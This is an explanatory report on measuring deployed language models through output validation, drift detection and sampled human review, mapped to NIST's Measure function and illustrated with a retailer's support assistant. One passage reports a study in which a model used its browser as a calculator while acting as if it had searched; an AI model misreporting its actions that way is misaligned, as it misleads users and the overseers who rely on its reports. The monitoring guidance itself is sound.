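# Output validation, drift detection and sampled human review for measuring deployed language models

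## Why a deployed language model has to be measured, and three ways to do it

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece using probabilities computed from the text so far. Companies build such models into products that answer customers, summarise documents or write code. Before release, developers usually test the model on a fixed list of tasks. After release, people use the deployed system, which consists of the model, its prompts (including the operator's standing instructions), the documents that a search step retrieves for it, its tools, its filters and the software that serves it. Any of these parts can cause a wrong answer. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a practitioners' account from the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that a customer can get a wrong answer because the search step fetched the wrong document and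 the model reported it accurately, or because the search step fetched the right document and the model's answer departed from it.

Suppose a retailer's customer-support assistant gives 50,000 answers a week, and 4% of them, or 2,000, are wrong. A real retailer would know from its logs how many answers the assistant gave, but not how many were wrong. Much of the work of measurement is finding out the number of wrong answers.

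### What tests before release leave open

The same question can get different answers on different runs. This is partly deliberate, because a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each piece of text. At temperature zero the software should always take the most likely piece, but the outputs still vary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that a server processes many requests together, that the other requests in the batch slightly alter the computed probabilities, and that successive requests may go to different hardware. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and therefore the rest of the text. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at temperature zero for one small,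 older model and 9% for another.

When a model repeats a task, its success can vary as well as its wording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. For each task they took the share of successful runs, p, and computed (2p − 1)². A task that succeeds every time or fails every time scores 1, four successes in five score 0.36, and an even split would score 0. The average score across tasks was low for all the models. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also changed results, much more for some models than for others.

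A test report can show a pass for a question that the model sometimes gets wrong. If the retailer's assistant answers a certain refund question correctly nine times in ten, a test that includes the question once will probably record a pass, but one in ten customers who ask it will get a wrong answer.

Test authors write the questions they expect people to ask, and systems often do worse on other questions. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports that in one competition for AI agents, average scores were 11.3 points lower on the private tests than on the public ones. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that changing a test's format can also change measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points.

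Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used real conversations from 2023 and 2024 to study the mismatch between training prompts and test prompts. They trained small models on prompts from one period, one group of users or one region, and tested them on prompts from another. Each model was compared with a twin whose training data matched the test prompts, and a third model picked the better answer. On prompts from a later period, the mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. On prompts from a different group of users, it lost about 87% and won 2%. These percentages don't measure a fall in accuracy, and a large general-purpose model may perform much better than the small ones tested.

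Surprisingly, the shift over time harmed the answers far less than the shift between user groups, even though it was the larger of the two by their main measure of similarity between sets of prompts. It scored 0.54 (lower means a larger shift), against 0.61 for the shift between user groups and 0.96 for random samples of the same conversations. How much the inputs have changed is therefore a poor guide to how much worse the answers have become.

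The system changes as well. Many operators rent their model from a provider and reach it over the internet, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that providers may alter models for safety, cost or infrastructure reasons, often without notice. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 rented models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 models and 7 providers, with none at OpenAI. No provider confirmed a particular change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. A change does not necessarily make a model worse.

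Other changes come with a warning. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired and recommends testing the replacement thoroughly. Requests to a retired model fail. Even a better replacement can cause trouble. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams that run AI agents, reports that a newer model can break a workflow built around the old one, leaving a team to run both. The operator also makes its own changes whenever someone edits the prompt or uploads a new returns policy.

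Better tests before release can only narrow the gap. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe probably the most realistic attempt so far in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. At OpenAI, they took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer, had the new model write a replacement, and counted various kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur after release. They then counted again in live traffic. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the live rates. Even if the error were only a factor of two, a retailer that forecast 2,000 wrong answers a week could see anywhere from 1,000 to 4,000.

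The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live software, which is another reason to measure the whole deployed system. They also found that rates changed during a single release, and that for the typical behaviour this change was larger than the change between releases, although prompt updates during that time make the comparison less clear. A figure that is accurate on release day can therefore go out of date.

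### Three controls and the question each one answers

Output validation means automatically checking each output against stated requirements. The validator, which carries out the check, may be a simple rule, a longer program or another model. The retailer might require that every price in an answer match the catalogue and that every answer about refunds link to an existing policy page.

Drift detection looks for changes by comparing the system with its own past. Behavioural drift is a change in how the system responds to the same kind of input, as when the assistant refuses a test question about late parcels that it used to answer in two sentences. Input drift is a change in what users send, as when a postal strike triples the number of questions about late parcels, even though the assistant itself may not have changed.

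Sampled human review estimates how often the system is wrong by having people grade outputs chosen by a known random procedure. The random procedure is essential. Complaints and pop-up surveys also produce judgements on outputs, but they attract unhappy users, as a participant remarked at one of the workshops behind *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). From three hundred complaints, the retailer can conclude that at least some customers are dissatisfied, but it can't calculate an error rate.

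| Control | What it covers | What it misses | How fast it reports | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output validation | Every output, on the points that someone has written down as requirements | Errors that no requirement covers, and wrong answers that pass the check | Usually within seconds, so it can hold an answer back | Little per output for a rule, an extra model call for a model; staff time for false alarms |
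| Drift detection | Differences between the present and an earlier period | Errors that were there from the start; whether a change is for better or worse | Hours to days, depending on how often the comparison runs | Repeated test runs or analysis of logs, and an investigation after each alarm |
| Sampled human review | The correctness of a small random share of outputs | Most individual wrong answers, and rare kinds of failure | Days to weeks | The most per output, since trained people have to read each one |

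The cost of drift detection varies widely by method. Chauvin and colleagues priced three methods of checking one rented model every hour at $332, $146 and $0.14 a year. The cheapest uses a single piece of text from each check and the probabilities the model used to generate it. It was also the most sensitive of the three, but it doesn't show what has changed.

### The basic terms, with the support assistant's numbers

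A random sample is chosen by chance, with known odds. The retailer numbers the week's 50,000 answers and has a computer pick 400, giving each answer the same chance of being chosen.

An estimate is a figure for the whole, calculated from the sample. If reviewers find 16 wrong answers among the 400, the estimated error rate is 16/400, or 4%. Another 400 answers from the same week might have contained 11 or 21 wrong ones.

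A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. For an estimated rate p from n answers, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.04 and n = 400, this gives 2.1% to 5.9%, or roughly 1,000 to 3,000 wrong answers a week. The 95% means that over many repeated samples, about 95% of the ranges built this way contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many answers.

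The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a validator flags. The retailer's validator has a catch rate of 80%, so it flags 1,600 of the week's 2,000 wrong answers and lets 400 through.

The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the validator flags. Here it is 5%, so the validator flags 2,400 of the 48,000 correct answers. It flags 4,000 answers in all, a flag rate of 8%, and most of those flags are false alarms. Someone who mistook the flag rate for the error rate would think the assistant makes twice as many errors as it does.

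An LLM judge is a language model that grades the outputs of a language model. The retailer could give one the customer's question, the assistant's answer and the returns policy, and have it mark whether the answer agrees with the policy. The judge can assess meaning, which a simple rule cannot. But *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that an ordinary judge scores only from the material it receives and cannot fetch missing evidence. If that material includes last year's policy, the judge may well approve an answer that this year's policy makes wrong. Like any other validator, a judge therefore needs to have its catch rate and false alarm rate measured.

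### Why missing correct answers make all three necessary

If the retailer had the correct answer to every question as soon as the customer asked it, it could compare the assistant's answers with the correct ones, count the errors, and do without most of this apparatus. Engineers call these correct answers ground truth. For deployed systems, ground truth is often late, costly or missing, according to Rao and colleagues' report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Pan and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles insurance approvals, where the team learns of a mistake only later, from a financial loss or a delay to a patient's approval. Wrong answers also don't usually look wrong. Even leading models still give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

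The three controls deal with the lack of ground truth in different ways. Output validation checks answers against requirements that a machine can test. Drift detection compares the system's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. Sampled human review obtains ground truth, or the nearest thing that human graders can supply, but only for a few hundred answers at a time.

None of the three methods is enough for the retailer on its own. With only the validator, it has 4,000 flags but cannot turn them into an error rate, because that requires the validator's catch rate and false alarm rate, which have to be worked out from answers that people have already graded. With only drift detection, it gets no alarm if the assistant's error rate was 4% at launch and has stayed there. With only human review, it gets an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but the sample of 400 contains on average 16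 of the week's 2,000 wrong answers, and the other 1,984 go unnoticed. Review also can't reliably detect small changes. If the error rate rises from 4% to 5%, the sample will contain about 20 wrong answers instead of 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Practitioners seem to partly share this view. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of 31 respondents used human checking to evaluate the agents they run, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rules, with many using more than one method. These percentages are rough because the respondents were a small group of volunteers in 2025. In the interviews, every team that used an LLM judge paired it with human review. The teams sent answers with low confidence scores to experts and also reviewed a random sample of those with high scores. Without that sample, a team would have little chance of finding wrong answers that the judge had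 passed with high confidence.

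## What the NIST Measure function asks for and how to plan the measurement

A retailer that wants all three controls still has to decide what to measure with them. The AI Risk Management Framework, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 26 January 2023, describes in general terms what an organisation should find out about its AI systems. It covers AI systems of any kind in any industry.

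### The framework and its status

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and the organisation's attitude to risk, and applies to the other three. Map covers what the system is for, who uses it, what could go wrong, and how much risk the organisation will accept. Measure covers testing and monitoring for the risks found under Map, before release and regularly during use. Manage covers what the organisation does with the results. Organisations can choose which parts to use, and NIST warns against treating them as a checklist.

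NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary. In August 2026, NIST still had a notice on that page that a revised version was in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The parts of Measure most relevant to a running system don't mention those subjects, so much of their wording may survive, though the numbering could change.

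Any published "version 2.0" of the framework is worth checking against NIST's own pages. In mid-2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page offered version 1.0 and described it as under revision. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that in September 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its original name.

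The framework has two companion documents. The Playbook suggests actions for each part of the framework. NIST published the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024 to help organisations identify the risks particular to generative AI. The Profile also proposes actions for managing those risks.

### The parts of Measure that concern a running system

Measure has 22 numbered subcategories, 13 of which apply most directly to a deployed system. NIST doesn't group them by output validation, drift detection and sampled human review, so the matches in this table are a matter of judgement.

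| Subcategory | Subject | Main control | What the retailer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Choosing metrics, most significant risks first | All three | Write a measurement plan, including what it will leave out |
| 1.2 | Reassessing metrics and existing controls | Sampled human review | Recheck the validator's catch rate and false alarm rate |
| 2.3 | Performance in conditions like those of real use | Sampled human review | Grade real answers to real customers |
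| 2.4 | Monitoring in production | All three | Run all three controls every week |
| 2.5 | Validity and reliability, and their limits | Sampled human review, drift detection | Report error rates with confidence intervals; repeat test prompts |
| 2.6 | Safety, including response times | Output validation | Hold back dangerous answers before customers see them |
| 2.13 | Whether the measurements themselves work | Sampled human review, drift detection | Have two people grade the same answers; compare the unchanged system with itself |
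| 3.1 | Tracking known and new risks over time | Drift detection, sampled human review | Compare each month with earlier ones; add new kinds of failure to the list |
| 3.2 | Risks that are hard to measure | None fully | Keep a list of suspected problems and look for indirect evidence |
| 3.3 | Problem reports and appeals from users | None of the three | Provide a way to report an answer, and turn confirmed errors into test prompts |
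| 4.1 | Fitting the measurements to their setting | Sampled human review | Have returns staff help to define a wrong answer |
| 4.2 | Expert views on whether the system performs consistently | Sampled human review, drift detection | Show the results to returns staff and ask whether they match daily experience |
| 4.3 | Measurable improvements and declines | Drift detection, sampled human review | Compare error rates before and after each update |

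Of these, 2.4 comes closest to describing the whole apparatus. For 2.4, NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's chapter on this function, suggests integrity constraints (rules that data must satisfy) and control limits (bounds outside which a figure counts as abnormal). Integrity constraints are a form of output validation, and control limits are a tool for detecting drift. NIST also suggests using statistical tests or human experts to compare inputs and outputs in production with those seen in testing, and checking the correctness of outputs against ground truth as it becomes available.

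Under Measure 2.4, NIST's Playbook suggests that human reviewers track how the system handles unexpected data and how reliable its outputs are, but it does not say that they should choose outputs at random. A retailer whose staff read only the strangest conversations could reasonably say that it had followed this suggestion, but it could not estimate the system's error rate from those conversations.

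For 2.3, NIST suggests measuring false positive and false negative rates against ground truth from the setting where the system is used. The retailer's validator has a false positive rate, or false alarm rate, of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%, which is the share of wrong answers it misses. If the retailer calculated these rates from last year's questions, they may no longer hold after a change to the returns policy. This is why 1.2 covers existing controls as well as new ones.

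Under 2.5, NIST raises construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. An LLM judge that grades answers against last year's returns policy fails this requirement because it measures only agreement with that document. The retailer has to show separately that the document is right. To estimate uncertainty, NIST suggests methods including confidence intervals and bootstrapping, which recalculates a figure on many random resamples of the same data to see how much it varies.

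The safety subcategory, 2.6, includes failing safely when a system goes beyond its knowledge. For example, if a customer asks whether a heater is still safe to use after a recall and the assistant can't find the recall notice, it should pass the question to a member of staff. Sampled review is too slow and too sparse for such cases, so the main safeguard has to be a check on every answer.

Measurements can also mislead the people who rely on them. NIST warns under 2.13 that organisations can oversimplify metrics or game them. If the retailer rewarded a team for lowering the validator's 8% flag rate, the team could halve it by loosening the rules, without improving any answers.

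Under 3.1, which covers tracking risks over time, NIST suggests comparing the system with human performance or with a simpler system, and comparing users' feedback with internal measures. Under 3.2, which covers risks that are hard to measure, it suggests user research and bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find faults. Under 3.3, it suggests measuring how many people know about and use the reporting channel. The retailer needs that figure to interpret its complaint counts, which might double just because it moved the "report this answer" button to a more visible place.

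The suggestions for the last group are about whether the measurements match what people see in practice. Under 4.2, NIST suggests counting how often people override the system. If returns staff reverse the assistant's decision on 200 refunds in a week when the estimated error rate for refunds is close to zero, either the staff or the estimate must be wrong. Under 4.3, it suggests setting a numerical baseline and recording how much performance varies after each update. Without a baseline, the retailer can't tell a decline from a weakness that was there at launch.

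### What NIST leaves to the operator

The text of Measure specifies no method, sample size or threshold. The Playbook names some kinds of method but gives no numbers. This follows from the framework's design, since rules on sample size that suited a hospital would make little sense for a shop.

With this freedom, two companies can both say they monitor in production while doing very different things. If one retailer has staff grade 400 answers a week and another has them grade 20 a month, both have arguably addressed 2.4. But if 4% of the second retailer's answers are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain no wrong answers in about 44% of months (0.96²⁰).

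NIST began to offer more help with method in August 2026, when it released a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage procedure for designing evaluations to suit an organisation's own objectives. The comment period ended on 6 October 2026.

Practitioners' own difficulties show why general rules are hard to write. For the NIST report on monitoring, numbered AI 800-4 and published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and a larger one had 157 participants. They also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they found into six categories of monitoring:

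- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service stays available and consistent
- human factors, or how people and the system interact
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and policies
- large-scale impacts on people and society

The three controls belong mainly to the first category. In that category, Rao and colleagues found that participants worried more about how to monitor than about what to monitor. Some asked whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review when performance moved away from them. Others asked how to recognise that a model had become stale. One asked how to measure drift when a team keeps intervening in response to what it measures. The retailer could face this problem if its engineers corrected the assistant every time it failed a test prompt, because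 its test score would rise while its answers to other questions might not improve.

Besides the lack of ground truth, long-term tracking is difficult because some effects only become visible after a long wait and with extra logging. Participants also had no settled way to compare several candidate models, and one complained that people ignore the uncertainty in their monitoring results. These findings come from notes and a selected set of papers, so they are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult but don't show how common each difficulty is.

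Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks as open questions. An operator has to decide both before the field settles them, and it can state its choices before it starts collecting data.

### Defining a failure and how serious it is

The retailer must first define "wrong", because every later figure depends on that definition. Some of the material should already exist, since under the Map function NIST asks organisations to document the likely costs of errors, the size of each possible impact and the level of risk they will tolerate. The retailer's returns staff should help with the definition because they know which mistakes cause trouble.

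A workable definition might count an answer as wrong if it contradicts the catalogue, the customer's order record or the policy in force when the assistant answered, or if it leaves out a condition that would change what the customer should do. People often dispute whether a policy change makes earlier answers wrong. Under this definition it doesn't, so if the returns period changes on Friday, Thursday's answers are still judged against the old period.

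The retailer also needs to decide how to grade unnecessary refusals. If the assistant declines to answer a simple question about delivery times, it has said nothing false but hasn't helped the customer. The retailer could count this as a wrong answer or record it in a separate category. Either choice can work if graders apply it consistently. The retailer should also record which component caused each wrong answer, because a faulty search step and a model that misreads a correct page need different repairs.

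Errors also differ greatly in their consequences. Suppose the week's 2,000 wrong answers break down like this:

| Severity | Meaning | Example | Answers a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Could injure someone or expose another person's data | Tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe | 20 |
| Moderate | Could cost the customer money or a right | Gives 60 days for returns when the limit is 30 | 480 |
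| Minor | Wastes the customer's time | Links to the wrong help page | 1,500 |

A single error rate would hide changes within this table. If minor errors fell from 1,500 to 1,000 while severe errors tripled from 20 to 60, total errors would drop to 1,540 and the error rate would fall from 4% to about 3.1%, even though the assistant had become more dangerous.

The table also affects the choice of control. Severe errors make up 0.04% of all answers, so only about 15% of random samples of 400 answers would contain even one. The retailer can estimate its overall error rate from a sample of that size, but for severe errors it needs checks aimed at particular subjects, such as recalls.

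The retailer will need to revise its definitions as new kinds of failure turn up. A revision can change the error rate even when the assistant hasn't changed, so the retailer should number each version and have reviewers regrade some old answers under the new one. The difference between the two sets of grades shows how much of the apparent change comes from the new wording.

### Choosing what to count

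An error rate also needs a unit. The retailer could count single answers, whole conversations or, where the assistant acts for the customer, complete tasks.

Even counting answers requires deciding which ones to include. If 10,000 of the 50,000 weekly answers are greetings and acknowledgements that can hardly be wrong, the 2,000 errors fall among the other 40,000. The error rate is 4% if the greetings and acknowledgements are included and 5% if they aren't. A retailer that started or stopped including them partway through the year could mistake the change in the error rate for drift.

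A conversation is closer than a single answer to what a customer experiences. Suppose the average conversation contains four answers, which makes 12,500 conversations a week. If every wrong answer fell in a different conversation, 2,000 conversations, or 16%, would contain an error. If each affected conversation had four answers, all wrong, only 500 conversations, or 4%, would contain one. If errors were independent and every conversation had exactly four answers, the figure would be 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. The retailer therefore can't calculate the share of conversations with an error from the share of answers that are wrong, and needs people to read whole conversations.

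When reviewers read whole conversations, the usual formula for a confidence interval would give too narrow a range, because it assumes that each answer was drawn separately. Answers from one conversation tend to resemble each other, since an assistant that misunderstands a question early on may repeat the mistake. A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per conversation and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 1.9, so grading 400 answers from 100 conversations would give about as much information as grading 210 answers drawn separately.

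When an assistant carries out a task, its text may not show whether the work got done. Suppose the retailer lets its assistant issue refunds. The assistant must find the order, check that it qualifies, send the payment instruction and confirm the amount. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). In practice, the assistant may notice a failed step and repeat it, or it may confirm a refund that never reached the customer. The retailer has to check the payment system to know whether the refund went through.

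For the support assistant, the answer is a sensible main unit because the validator checks single answers. The retailer can add a smaller review of whole conversations to find customers who kept repeating a question without getting it resolved, and count refunds as tasks. It should report the three rates separately and give the unit for each, because a "4% error rate" could otherwise refer to answers, conversations or tasks.

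### Deciding what to log

For each answer, the retailer should log what reviewers need to judge it: the customer's message, the earlier messages in the conversation, the documents the search step retrieved, and the answer the customer saw. The log should also include the prompt version, the model name the provider returned, settings such as temperature, and any actions the assistant took with its tools. When the error rate changes, engineers can use these records to check whether a prompt edit or a new model came before the change.

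The retailer should also log the validator's decision and the version of its rules. If the validator blocks an answer and the assistant writes another, the retailer should keep both. Without the blocked answer, reviewers couldn't tell whether the validator had caught an error or raised a false alarm.

These records often come from several systems. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to log activity across distributed infrastructure, where different machines handle different parts of the work. The retailer may have separate logs for searches, model requests and orders. If it gives each answer an identifier and passes that identifier to every system involved, staff can later link the records for that answer.

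NIST's text sets no retention period, so the retailer has to choose one based on how it uses the logs. A customer wrongly told that the return limit is 60 days may not discover the mistake until the shop rejects the parcel two months later. Keeping full records for 90 days leaves time to investigate. Comparing this December with last December requires older data, but weekly counts and a set of graded answers with personal details removed would be enough. The retailer might keep those for two years. The law may require a different period for some records.

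The log contains customers' private messages, which is a stronger reason to delete it than storage costs. Those are unlikely to affect the decision, because at 20 kilobytes per answer, including the retrieved documents, a week's log takes up about one gigabyte.

### Limiting the privacy risk

People tell a support assistant more than their request requires. A customer who wants to return a coat after the deadline may explain that she was in hospital. Removing her name and address does not remove the medical detail. Rao and colleagues cite research on real chatbot conversations in which automatic detectors of personal information mostly missed such sensitive material. They also note that timestamps and details of activity can help an outsider identify a user even when the user's identifier reveals nothing.

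Measure 2.10 covers privacy. For production data that contains sensitive details, NIST suggests access controls and written rules on who may use the data and for how long. It also suggests monitoring staff searches for patterns that single out individuals. The retailer could let reviewers open only the conversations in their assigned sample, and log each time they open one.

Removing information can make the measurement worse. If the retailer deletes order numbers and delivery dates, reviewers can't check whether the assistant gave the right date. The retailer could instead replace the order number with a random code and show reviewers only the fields that bear on the question. Reviewers will still be unable to judge some answers and should mark these as undecidable, because counting them as correct would understate the error rate.

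Published figures could also identify customers. A table of errors by town and product might include a group with only one customer, whom neighbours could recognise. The measures NIST lists include k-anonymity, which requires every record to share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. The retailer might therefore leave out any group of fewer than 20 customers. An LLM judge run by another company adds another risk, because each check sends that company part of a customer's conversation.

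### Writing down what will not be measured

Measure 1.1 covers the risks that an organisation will not or cannot measure, and NIST suggests recording the reason for each. This record is probably the easiest part of the plan to skip, because unmeasured risks don't appear in any chart.

Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's weekly answers are in languages that none of its reviewers read. The retailer grades a sample of the other 49,000 and estimates that 4% of those, or 1,960, are wrong. The error rate for the whole assistant would then be 3.9% if every answer in the unread languages were right, and 5.9% if every one were wrong. Grading more answers in the languages its reviewers read won't show where in that range the true rate lies. The retailer could hire reviewers for the missing languages, or publish the 4% as a figure for only the languages it checked.

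Other omissions are harder to bound. The retailer's logs contain nothing about customers who saw the assistant and left without asking a question. They also can't show whether a wrong answer last spring made someone shop elsewhere in the autumn. The plan should list each gap with a reason, the name of the person who accepted it and a review date. Interviews with former customers might give some idea of how much the second gap matters, and Measure 3.2 allows for this kind of indirect evidence.

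## Checking each output automatically

Once the retailer has written down what counts as a wrong answer, it can turn parts of that definition into checks that software runs on all 50,000 answers a week. Checks in ordinary code cost much less to run than checks that use another model, so Badagi and colleagues recommend using code wherever it can decide whether an answer passes and a model only for the rest. The retailer can also skip the model check for any answer that has already failed a code check.

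### Format and schema

Many assistants produce output for programs as well as people. The retailer's assistant might produce each answer as JSON, a text format that puts each value in a named field. One field could hold the message to the customer, another the policy page the message relies on, and a third whether the order qualifies for a refund. A schema lists the required fields and the type of value each may hold. A schema check reports any missing field or wrong type, such as the words "about forty dollars" where the schema requires a number.

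The next program can read any output that passes this check, but the values may still be wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 5,000 questions about text passages, each with a schema for the answer. GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema 99.97% of the time, but its whole answer matched the reference in only 48.6% of cases, with harder schemas weighted more heavily. The scoring counted "United States" in place of "American" as an error, so more of the answers were probably usable than that figure suggests. Other answers were clearly wrong, as when a model gave a product's target age as 25 to 35 although it was 15 to 35 in the meeting transcript.

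### How constrained decoding works

Operators can also prevent format errors. Constrained decoding stops the model from writing anything that would break the schema. The procedure works on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. The software turns the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules for valid text. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it can work out in advance which tokens the grammar allows at each point.
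2. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, as it normally would.
3. The software looks up the tokens that can validly follow the text so far. It masks out all the others by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.
5. It adds that token to the output and returns to step 2, until the output is complete.

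If p(v) is the model's original probability for an allowed token v, the new probability is p(v)/Z, where Z is the total original probability of all allowed tokens. Suppose the refund field must contain "true" or "false", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, "true" 0.30, "false" 0.10 and everything else 0.10. Masking leaves only "true" and "false", so Z is 0.40 and their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. If the order doesn't qualify for a refund, the most likely output now has a valid format but the wrong value.

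The guarantee also depends on the software that enforces it. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested six constrained decoding tools on about 10,000 real schemas, counting how many schemas each tool accepted and how often the output then satisfied the schema. For simple schemas that describe function calls, the tools accepted 86% to 100%, and at least 93% of the resulting outputs were valid. On a collection of schemas with 100 to 500 fields, OpenAI's tool accepted only 9%, but all of its outputs were valid. An open-source tool called Guidance accepted 60% and produced valid output for about two-thirds of those. Another, Outlines, accepted 47% and produced valid output for 6% of those, largely because it ran out of time. The tools have probably improved since January 2025, but an ordinary schema check afterwards takes so little computation that the retailer should keep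 it. The check also catches output cut off by a length limit.

The effect on speed varies as much as coverage does. Guidance more than halved the time per token in some of these tests, because it fills in text automatically where the grammar leaves only one option. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), constrained decoding made small models take 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on a set of school mathematics problems.

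### Whether constrained decoding makes answers worse

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot make the correct answer less likely if the grammar permits that answer and the prompt, the required format and the model's preceding reasoning stay the same. At every step, the formula above divides the probability of the correct token by a Z no greater than 1, so that probability rises or stays the same. In their tests on open models, masking matched or improved accuracy, and the gains were most consistent when the grammar also limited what the answer field could contain. However, their scoring counts a correct answer in an unreadable format as wrong, so part of the gain comes from readability.

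Asking for a format in the prompt can lower a model's accuracy even without masking. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free answers, answers in a requested format, and answers in the same format with masking. Across six open models, it found a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of those, the request alone was enough to produce the effect. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy or improved when asked for a format. For the open models, letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the format recovered most of the lost accuracy.

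*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. In its tests on three models, masking caused most of the accuracy loss, lowering accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 percentage points, with the largest drop on Llama-3.1-8B. Geng and colleagues had found small gains from masking on a version of the same model, so the result evidently depends on the task, the prompt and the software as well as the model. The retailer can't predict the effect from published results, so it should grade a few hundred of its own answers with and without masking before switching it on.

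*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that the model writes each field's name before its value, so the name influences the value. Renaming "refund_allowed" to "refund_denied_reason" could change the model's decisions as well as the label. The retailer should log such a change as it would a prompt edit.

### Business rules, arithmetic and tool calls

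A business rule compares the answer with the retailer's own records. The code looks up each price, date and order number in the answer and repeats any calculations. If a customer asks for the total on an $80 jacket with 15% off and $4 delivery, the code computes $72 and flags an answer of $70.

Such a rule shows that a figure matches a record. The assistant can still quote the correct price of the wrong jacket, or give the correct 30-day limit but leave out that sale items can't be returned. In free text, code that looks for "30 days" may also fail to recognise "a month". Putting the figures in separate fields helps, but the message to the customer can then disagree with the fields, so the retailer needs another rule to compare them.

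If the assistant can take actions, code should check each one before it happens. For a refund, the code can check that the assistant is allowed to use the refund tool, that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the amount is no more than the customer paid, and that the order hasn't already been refunded. The code should get the customer's identity from the login system, because the assistant could get it wrong.

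These checks can limit the damage from a mistaken refund, but they can't detect whether the customer wanted it. A customer with two recent orders may get a valid refund for the one she meant to keep. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of tool calls that satisfied the schema but contained the wrong values.

Missing actions are even harder to notice. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Their outputs were 79% to 100% valid without constrained decoding and 100% valid with it. In one task, the model had to run a search and then send an email. The smallest model only ran the search, but its output passed because the schema required only one action. Another model sent the email, but the body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The retailer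 could catch a missing refund by checking that every message saying "I have refunded you" matches a completed refund.

An action that runs without an error isn't necessarily correct. Hedayati Pirouzan (2026), in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, had a model design 150 electronic circuits, then checked their structure and ran them in a simulator. Sixteen circuits failed the structural check but ran without any warning, seven passed it but wouldn't run, and ten failed both. In a separate demonstration, a circuit with one loose connection gave 5.00 volts in the simulator instead of 2.50, again with no warning. Adding a second check helps more when it finds errors the first one misses.

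### Support in the retrieved documents

A groundedness check tests whether the retrieved documents support the assistant's answer. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The system splits the answer into separate factual claims. For each claim, it gives a judge model the claim, the user's question and the retrieved passages, and tells the judge to use no outside knowledge. If the evidence is vague or incomplete, the claim counts as unsupported.

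A claim that the passages don't support may still be true. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates claims that the passages support, claims they contradict, and claims they neither support nor contradict. If the assistant adds that a wool coat shouldn't go in the dryer, the check may flag this good advice because no help page mentions it. An answer can also be wrong even though an outdated policy page fully supports it.

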